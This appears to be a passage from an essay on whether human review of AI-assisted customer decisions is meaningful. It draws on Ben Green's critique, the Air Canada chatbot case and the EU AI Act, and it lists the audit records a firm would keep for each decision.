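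Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He concluded that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems. The experiments in which reviewers missed most of the harder errors support his claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms. Green would require institutions to first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

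A nominal reviewer gives a firm that answers customers little legal protection. Air Canada would have gained little by showing that an employee had glanced at the chatbot's answer, because the airline would still have been responsible for it. The risk falls mainly on the reviewer, whom the firm can discipline for approving a mistake even if it allowed only 18 seconds to find it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the law can require more than a human's presence. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under the guidance on Article 22, it similarly matters whether the reviewer could have changed the decision. A court or regulator can investigate these conditions more easily than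 compliance with a general duty to keep a human involved.

This reply is only partly convincing. A competent reviewer with full authority can still miss errors, and none of these rules sets a minimum time for each review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. They also do not prevent a firm from writing "authority to override" into a job description and then penalising staff who use it. But the duties make nominal review easier to expose. If one person approved 1,500 refusals in a day and changed none, according to the logs, the firm will struggle to call that meaningful involvement. The refusals might all have been right, so the firm would also need test results on which errors its reviewers catch.

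### Records that show who decided and why

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends an auditable chain from the source data to the final effect, with separate entries for the model's output, the decision and the action. Suppose a model drafts a reply that wrongly allows a return after 40 days, a reviewer approves it, and the payment system issues a £60 refund. If a dispute follows and the firm has kept only the message it sent, it can't tell whether the model or the reviewer introduced the mistake.

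For each output that affects a customer, a firm would need to record:

- the customer's message, and any documents the model retrieved to answer it;
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the policy or codebook in use at the time;
- the model's output before anyone edited it;
- who reviewed the output, what they could see, how long they took, and whether they had the authority to change it;
- what the reviewer decided, with a short reason for any change or for a refusal that the customer could contest;
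- what the firm then did, such as sending a message or making a payment, and when;
- any request for a person, when the customer reached one, and what that person did about the problem;
- any challenge to the decision, who reconsidered it, and the result.

The last two entries are easy to neglect. The logs in New York City's proposal would record whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but Brinsa notes on his website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, that they would not show whether anyone then corrected the charge or returned the call.

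For analysis, a firm needs a record of the codebook, the model and prompt, how it drew the audit sample, the human labels, whether the people labeling had seen the model's answer, and the corrected totals. It rarely needs a named decision-maker for each of 10,000 labels. For a client report, the firm should also record the name of the person who checked each source and quotation, which would have revealed the gap in Deloitte's checking before publication.

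Firms should also record their pre-launch tests, their regular audits and what they changed as a result. Unlike a record that explains a single reply, these show whether the firm took reasonable care overall, which was the standard Air Canada failed to meet.

The records contain personal data, which the GDPR forbids storing for longer than necessary, so a firm cannot keep them all indefinitely. Six months may still be too short, since fifteen months passed between Moffatt's chat and the tribunal's decision. A firm can set a retention period that covers the usual time for bringing a claim, restrict who can read the records, and suspend deletion as soon as a customer complains.
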